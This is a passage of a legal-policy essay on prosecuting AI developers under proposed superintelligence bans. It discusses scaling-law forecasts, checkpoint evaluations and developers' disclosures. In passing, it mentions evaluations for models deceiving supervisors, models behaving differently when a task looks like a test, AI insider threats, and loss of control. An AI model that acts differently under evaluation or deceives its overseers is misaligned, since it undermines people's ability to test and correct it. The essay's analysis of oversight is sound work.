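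Managers who know how prosecutors prove purpose may stop writing down targets and avoid asking what the finished system will be able to do. That would protect them only up to a point, because courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. A legislature could respond by requiring developers to file a capability target before any large run and making it a crime to file a false one. MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to report technical details, but a court could not learn from those what the developers hoped to build.

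## How well scaling experiments predict the finished system

A laboratory can file an honest capability target only if it can forecast what its training run will produce. Its managers also need a forecast to believe that a run will end in superintelligence. A prosecutor who wants to show that the capability gap was small has to say what the rest of the training would have added. The example laboratory finishes its twenty scaling experiments about 70 days before the system is ready. At that point, nearly everything its staff know about the outcome comes from curves fitted to much smaller models.

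Developers have become good at using such curves to forecast how well a base model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what the finished system will be able to do.

### The formula

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the text, the software takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is the average of these values. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 15% would have a loss of 1.90, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

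A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

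Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, making the model ten times larger divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and training on ten times as much text divides the text penalty by about 1.9.

As a rule of thumb, a training run takes roughly 6ND operations. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This approximation became standard after a 2020 paper whose authors included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

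### From the experiments to the main run

The example's main run trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 83 trillion tokens, and the largest scaling experiment uses 1/500 as many operations. If the laboratory shrinks the model and the text in equal proportion, it divides each by the square root of 500, about 22. The experiment then trains a model with 89 billion parameters on 3.7 trillion tokens.

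For the main run, N^α is about 15,200, so the size penalty is 406.4/15,200, or 0.027. D^β is about 7,900, so the text penalty is 410.7/7,900, or 0.052. Adding both penalties to E gives a loss of 1.77.

| Run | Operations | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest experiment | 10^22 | 6.3 billion | 0.26 trillion | 0.189 | 0.261 | 2.14 |
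| Largest experiment | 2×10^24 | 89 billion | 3.7 trillion | 0.077 | 0.124 | 1.89 |
| Main run | 10^27 | 2 trillion | 83 trillion | 0.027 | 0.052 | 1.77 |

The model from the largest experiment typically gives the right token a probability of about 15%, and the main run would raise that to about 17%. Nobody could tell from those two percentages whether the finished system would beat experts at 20 kinds of work or at 51.

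Hoffmann's constants describe DeepMind's text and its methods of 2022, so a laboratory would fit its own. Fitting them can introduce error even into the forecast of the loss. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts, fitted the same formula again and got rather different constants, with β at about 0.37. With their constants, the loss falls by 0.085 between the largest experiment and the main run, compared with 0.122 with Hoffmann's. A laboratory that had measured a loss of 1.89 in its largest experiment would therefore forecast 1.81 using Epoch AI's constants or 1.77 using Hoffmann's.

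### The prediction for GPT-4

According to its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a simpler law, in which loss depends only on the amount of computation, to models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results. The final loss, which OpenAI measured on company code it had kept out of the training text, was very close to the prediction.

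That was a 10,000-fold jump, far larger than the 500-fold jump the example laboratory needs. A competent laboratory can presumably forecast its base model's loss before the main run.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. The predictions were fairly accurate, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some abilities remained hard to predict. It was also reporting on its own forecasts, and companies can choose not to publish forecasts that fail.

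### From loss to tasks

The law would depend on how well a system performs tasks, not on its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often task scores can be predicted from loss. They used results from an earlier project in which researchers had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a simple curve as loss fell, which a developer could extend to predict a bigger model's score. On the other tasks, scores fell as the models got bigger, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly.

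Abrupt improvements matter most here. If the laboratory's small models do not beat experts at any task, the staff have no trend to extrapolate and cannot tell whether the main run will produce a sudden improvement.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small choices in how an experiment was set up could change the result. On one task, which of two collections of training text looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research projects had in common. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one project and an erratic one in the other, and the projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In a trial, each side's expert could probably find a reasonable-looking set-up that supported that side's case.

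The study is limited because the models in one of the two projects had at most a billion parameters, and small models often do little better than guess. According to the study, better techniques may make such predictions reliable, just as they made training itself reliable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in a model's size, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, so long as the pretraining data stays the same. That condition is hard for a large laboratory to meet. Meta changed its data partway through training Llama 3, and the K2 team did the same. If the example laboratory plans similar changes, its small experiments would have to include them.

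In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 newer and larger models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. All had published weights, and all were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. However, he fitted the formula to the same 19 models, so this result doesn't show how well it would predict a new model's score.

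He also found that among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the leading open models improved overall, so about half of those models' improvement came from something other than pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for its base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks the many methods developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text. If he is right, a laboratory that can forecast a model's loss already knows most of what matters about the finished system.

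Two days later the evaluation nonprofit METR published an analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

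Anyone who extended the old line in February would have expected a fall of about 0.017 by November, but the new line gives 0.117. At first sight, this makes it harder to hold developers to their forecasts.

But the chart plots loss against dates, whereas a scaling law relates loss to parameters and text, so OpenAI's staff may have predicted every point correctly. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would be a much better test. *gw's Shortform*, by the forum user gw (2026), suggests how the break could have happened without surprising the company. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. That is speculation, though it fits the timing.

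Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how they divide text into tokens. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, but thezvi doubts this. Another worry is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code. This worry is less serious because Ivanov got much the same results with code, web pages or a mixture of other text.

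A note that METR published on 5 December fits less well with Pachocki's view. As Techkoll reports, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in the loss. Three METR researchers suggested, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that this skill can improve while loss barely changes or lag while loss falls. Whatever the cause, someone who knew in advance how fast OpenAI's loss would fall in 2026, and assumed that capability gains would speed up with it, would have overestimated those gains.

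Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is close to right for the forecasts that outsiders have seen, though it is a slight exaggeration given OpenAI's forecast for the programming exercises.

### What post-training adds

Loss measures only the base model, so it does not reflect anything that happens at stage 5. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using loss alone as a limit on AI development, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

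His examples are striking. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports, they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces more of the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
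| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. A developer who forecast capability from loss alone would have ranked it first. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to thezvi, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

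Loss is still some indication of a model's capability. 机器之心 reported that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above the company's best public model. But the example laboratory could forecast its base model's loss perfectly and still be badly wrong about the system it has at stage 6.

The gains from post-training also vary with what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began improving faster at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and use more computation for each answer. One of its four measures, based on a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for such conditions. So a laboratory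 would need a separate forecast for each kind of work, and its forecasts would probably be worst for the kinds it had not trained on.

Developers may learn to predict post-training as well. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "log-linear" gains over thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. Suppose the example laboratory's model beats experts at 36 kinds of work after a day and a half of post-training and at 41 after three days. If the pattern held, it would reach 46 after six days and 51, the assumed line for superintelligence, on the twelfth and last day. The managers would have a usable forecast by the third day, with nine days left. They would have had it when they launched the main run only if they had already tried the same post-training on their small models and found that the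 results carried over.

### What a good forecast would change

Suppose the staff forecast after the experiments that the finished system will beat experts at 55 kinds of work. How much the managers can learn from this depends on how far such forecasts usually miss. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the system has about a 91% chance of beating experts at 51 or more. If the standard deviation is 15, the chance is only 61%. If the forecast were 40 instead, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000 with the smaller standard deviation and 23% with the larger one.

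Accurate forecasts would therefore let managers judge earlier, from the experiments rather than post-training, whether the system will be superintelligent. If the forecast were 60 with the small error, they would be more than 99% sure of superintelligence before they launched the main run. An English jury could infer from the launch that they intended to build superintelligence, even if all they wanted was a coding assistant. With the large error, the same forecast would make them only about 73% sure. They could then truthfully say that they did not know what they would get, and the experiments would be research.

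Under the Model Penal Code, an early forecast matters less for managers who did not want superintelligence. Their belief that training will produce it can replace purpose only at the last act needed to produce it, and by then they would probably have the programme's best forecast.

Managers who do want superintelligence get little help from a bad forecast, since low odds are no defence in English law.

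Of the tests for how far the accused has gone, New York's depends most on how well scaling experiments predict the finished system. Crane's version in *Rizzo* requires that the crime would have happened "in all reasonable probability" without interference. A prosecutor could hardly claim this at the launch if the laboratory's own forecast gave a 61% chance of success, but could if it gave 99%. Even an excellent forecast would probably not make the experiments themselves dangerously near to the crime, because the decision to launch and 70 days of training would still lie ahead. The forecast affects the probable desistance test less directly, since managers who expect to succeed are less likely to give up.

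The substantial-step test should depend less on the forecast, because it concerns what the accused has already done. A forecast can still help to corroborate purpose, since managers who launch the main run the day after reading that it will produce a superintelligent system give stronger evidence of their purpose than managers who launch it without knowing this. Judges who follow Posner in *Gladish*, or the Ninth Circuit, would give the forecast more weight, because they ask whether the crime would have followed if nobody had intervened.

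Three rules hardly depend on prediction. The last-act test depends only on what the managers still had to do, at least if superintelligence was their purpose. In England, whether an act is more than merely preparatory depends on whether the accused has begun the crime itself. The strict unequivocality test judges conduct as if it were seen in a silent film, and engineers fitting a curve would look the same on film whether or not the curve predicts accurately.

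Prediction makes no difference to a threshold offence either, since the managers can work out 6ND before they start.

### A measurement that would settle it

The missing evidence is a record of forecasts that developers recorded before a training run and then checked against the finished system. Each forecast should cover the tasks that the legal definition depends on, account for the effects of post-training, and give a range of error. After ten or so large runs, a court could see whether a laboratory's forecasts were usually off by 3 kinds of work or by 15.

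The record would have to be the laboratory's own, because Lourie and colleagues found that a trend in one group's models may not appear in another's. It would also have to cover jumps in scale as large as the one to the main run. The example laboratory could test its method by using its smallest experiments to predict its largest, but that jump is only 200 times, while the jump to the main run is 500 times. To test a larger jump, it would need its records from earlier models, or even smaller experiments.

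Even if a laboratory's forecasts had all been accurate, they would presumably have covered only systems that fell short of superintelligence, so the laboratory would be extending its curves past the last system anyone had checked. This may not matter much if progress near the threshold of superintelligence is smooth. But if abilities improve suddenly there, as they did on some of the 46 tasks, the laboratory could be wrong about the run at issue in court despite an excellent forecasting record.

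## What a checkpoint evaluation proves against a developer

Once the main run is under way, the staff can start checking their forecast against the model. The example laboratory evaluates a checkpoint every 5.8 days, and its managers then decide whether to continue. An alarming result would help the prosecution if the managers continued and the defense if they stopped.

### How developers test a checkpoint

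A checkpoint of a base model is hard to test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. So evaluators usually give a copy a little extra training, connect it to tools such as a code editor, and set it tasks on which they can compare its results with human work. The leading companies focus on dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computers, doing AI research unaided and deceiving supervisors.

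These tests do not measure superintelligence as the American bill defines it. A checkpoint could do alarmingly well on all of them and still be worse than people at most kinds of work. A very high score on the AI research tests would be good evidence that the system has one of the bill's forbidden traits, but much weaker evidence that it will become superintelligent.

Companies have mostly set their own testing schedules. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (a measure that also counts better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months of other improvements. The fourfold rule is much less demanding than testing every tenth of the run. If the example laboratory applied it from the first checkpoint, it would test again only at the fourth, because the next test would fall due at 1.6×10^27 operations, after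 the programme had ended.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign promise to run lighter tests during development, at "trigger points" that they may define by time or training compute. They also set acceptable risk levels in advance and promise to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable.

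A bad result does not always require a company to stop. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company would halt development of a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated research leads to measures that do not include a halt in training. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for threats from insiders (human or AI), and assess its models' alignment systematically.

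The tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A forum post, *wunan's shortform*, noted that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation, meaning models already got nearly full marks. A saturated test can't clear a developer, since the next model would get nearly full marks whether it was slightly better or far better. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, which makes any result less certain.

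METR explains that Anthropic also relies on internal monitoring and a staff survey to judge how much AI is speeding up its research. But in its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

### A warning that a developer knew about

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows what a warning to a developer can look like. No ban was in force, but a prosecutor enforcing one would look for records like the company's.

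Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where the rate of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

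METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

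Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the company had written a day earlier that it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

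That wording would help the company against a charge of possessing a system with a forbidden trait, because the company does not concede that any existing model has one. It would help less against a charge of attempt, because an attempt usually involves a system that does not exist yet. A company that has told investors it expects its future models to speed up research this much can hardly claim later that the speed-up surprised it. The filing is also harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's blog post.

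Still, a developer can expect a result without aiming at it, and a doubled pace of research is not superintelligence. People who knew the evidence well also disagreed about what it meant. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by July.

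The public cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A court could order the company to produce the evidence, but might learn only that the managers knew they could have crossed the line, which is better evidence of recklessness than of intention.

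### The test as an act, as proof and as a precaution

Evaluating a checkpoint doesn't usually make the model more capable. It is a step towards the crime only if the managers use the result to reach superintelligence, for example by choosing the post-training tasks that would take the model from 45 kinds of work to 51. Managers who use the result to decide whether to stop are trying to avoid the crime.

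Some evaluations carry more legal risk for the laboratory. Evaluators may train a copy of a checkpoint intensively on a dangerous task to find out the most it could do. Under the British draft, that training could itself be an offence if the task is breaking into networks. Under the American ban on possession, the copy might be the laboratory's first system to display a forbidden trait. ControlAI's draft also includes evaluation methods in its definition of automated AI research, so a laboratory that let AI agents invent its safety tests might be pursuing a forbidden objective.

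A test result is evidence of what a person knew only from the day that person read it. For example, a result from the sixth checkpoint does not show what the managers knew when they launched the run five weeks earlier. It also does not show what a manager who never saw it knew.

The laboratory's lawyers would present the same test as a precaution. A careful developer would be expected to have an evaluation tied to a rule for stopping. Under the British draft, a court judging recklessness must consider any precautions beyond the required ones, unless they were meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than prevent its development.

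That exception would exclude a lot of safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This work makes a capable model safer to release, but it does nothing to keep it from becoming superintelligent.

### Why the decision matters more

Suppose two laboratories get the same alarming result, and one stops training while the other continues. A jury couldn't tell from the evaluations which laboratory was trying to build superintelligence, but it might be able to tell from their decisions. Amodei (2026) makes a related point about safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that avoiding a loss of control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

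The managers' knowledge and conduct also coincide when they make the decision. They may have launched the run innocently, given what they expected then, but they can't say the same if they approve another tenth of it after reading the result.

If the run continues by default, managers may do nothing after reading the evaluation. English law can punish people for failing to deal with a danger they created, at least when the offence requires only recklessness. In 1980 a squatter named James Miller fell asleep in a Birmingham house with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson in 1983 because he had started the fire and done nothing about it once he knew. Managers who started a training run and then read that it was becoming dangerous would be in a similar position. It is less clear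 that ignoring the result could be an attempt in England, since the Criminal Attempts Act requires an act, whereas the Model Penal Code expressly covers omissions.

A general promise to stop does not help the managers much. Amodei opposes a pause because he believes AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If a manager had said this, a prosecutor would ask which test result would have changed the manager's mind. If the manager could not name one, the promise would be weak evidence that the evaluations served as a precaution.

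### Three choices at the sixth checkpoint

When the main run reaches its sixth checkpoint, the laboratory has used 6.1×10^26 operations, about half the programme's total, and has about 35 days of training left. Suppose the managers want only a better coding assistant. Before the launch, their staff forecast that the finished system would beat experts at 40 kinds of work, well short of the 51 that would make it superintelligent. The staff now briefly post-train a copy of the checkpoint as a trial, and it does so well that they raise the forecast to 55.

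If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 3, the chance of superintelligence has gone from about 1 in 8,000 to 91%. But a forecast that has just moved by 15 was probably never that accurate. With a standard deviation of 15, the chance has gone from 23% to 61%. If the managers' lawyers argue that the forecasts were too rough to take seriously, they concede that the managers launched the run with nearly a one-in-four chance of building superintelligence.

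If the managers continue, they have probably still not attempted the result offence and are at most reckless, because even 91% is short of virtual certainty. But if the minutes record that a system at 55 could replace whole departments of experts and that the company should now plan to sell such a system, superintelligence has become part of the business plan. From then on, the managers have the purpose of building it, and each further approval is an act towards it.

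A developer that pauses after a warning has a good answer to the charge that it ignored the warning, as long as it pauses the activity the warning was about. Anthropic's recent restraint took several forms. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a halt to the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to training. The company also said that, for 14 days after training each frontier model, it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

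Only the training delay would clearly matter under a law on building superintelligence. The example laboratory never sells its system, so pausing release would change nothing. The 14-day wait would be more relevant to an offence of automating AI research. Anthropic calls it an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If the laboratory paused its run for 14 days and learned nothing, it would end up with the same checkpoint and the same forecast.

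Managers who never tested the checkpoint would carry on, still expecting 40.

| Choice | Evidence about the managers' aim | Recklessness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and continue | Some, especially if they broke their own rule for stopping | Likely | High, and they know it |
| Test and pause | Suggests they did not want superintelligence | Unlikely, unless the launch was already reckless | None from this run while it is paused |
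| Never test | None from this checkpoint | Depends on what they already suspected | Just as high, but they don't know it |

Under a law that punishes only conscious risk-taking, managers who never tested their system are less likely to be convicted than managers who tested theirs and continued, even though the systems are equally dangerous.

### What clause 8 presumes

Clause 8 of the British draft, which applies to the reckless version of the main offence, reduces that advantage. The court must find a substantial risk that the developer's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence, but it must presume that risk if those activities resulted in a material improvement in one of the four listed skills, or were materially connected with one.

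An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, based on the evidence "reasonably available at the relevant time". A prosecutor could argue that this evidence includes the results of tests the laboratory could easily have run. If the evaluation at the sixth checkpoint showed that the model was much better at breaking into networks than the company's last product, the presumption would almost certainly apply.

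But it would probably apply to nearly every frontier developer, since each new generation of models tends to be better at hacking, so most cases would depend on what the developer did about the risk. A developer is reckless if it failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The court must also consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk".

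Managers who continued after the sixth checkpoint would find this hard to answer. Managers who never tested could cite the words "the same knowledge" and argue that a reasonable person who knew as little as they did might also have gone ahead. The prosecutor would reply that a reasonable person with their expertise and 200,000 chips would have tested.

Clause 8 would not help to prove an attempt, but it would let prosecutors charge the completed offence instead.

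### The incentive not to test

One objection to rules like these is that they penalize developers for testing. A laboratory that gets an alarming result must either abandon an expensive training run or continue with a damaging document in its files. American law creates a similar problem with lead paint. People selling older houses must disclose any lead paint they know about but do not have to test for it, so they may prefer not to know.

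The American bill could make the problem worse. If a checkpoint displays a forbidden trait only when somebody tests it, the test itself might make the checkpoint illegal. Congress could fix this by exempting tests meant to detect the trait, provided that the laboratory reports the result and stops.

One reply is that deliberate ignorance is not always a defence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's deep fryer from a sample bought outside the United States, which therefore carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that the company could be treated as knowing about the patent infringement. Wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The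 case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

Managers who cancelled the sixth evaluation after an engineer warned them what it would show might meet both requirements. Managers who trusted the forecast of 40 would not, because they did not believe superintelligence was highly probable. The doctrine also concerns existing facts, like the patent, so it could cover what the checkpoint can do now but probably not what the finished system will be able to do. Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so it would rarely be enough for an attempt.

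Making the tests compulsory is a better reply. British drivers gain little by refusing a breath test, because refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence with much the same penalties as drink-driving. ControlAI's draft works in a similar way. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions for developers and may prescribe evaluation methods. Skipping a required precaution is punishable only by a fine. But if the lapse is connected with the risk, it is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary, and recklessness can carry a life sentence.

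Inspectors could also test the model themselves. Under clause 25 they may forbid the laboratory to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, presumably so that it can't train the model to pass. But a warning that only the government has seen doesn't prove what the managers knew. The Home Secretary would have to tell the managers at least the general conclusion before anyone could blame them for ignoring it.

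The draft also requires a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidental or unintended results. The scheme would cover only developers who could show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence, which gives them a reason to take those measures and then to look at the results. The Home Secretary would have six months to set out the details in regulations, but the offences would take effect after three months. A laboratory that found something alarming after the offences took effect but before the regulations were made would have to report it without knowing whether it was protected.

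The regulations should protect managers from prosecution for the report and for everything they did before it, on condition that they stop the run until the government replies. If managers could report the result of the sixth checkpoint and then finish the run without risk of prosecution, the scheme would protect the decision that matters most, which is whether to continue training.
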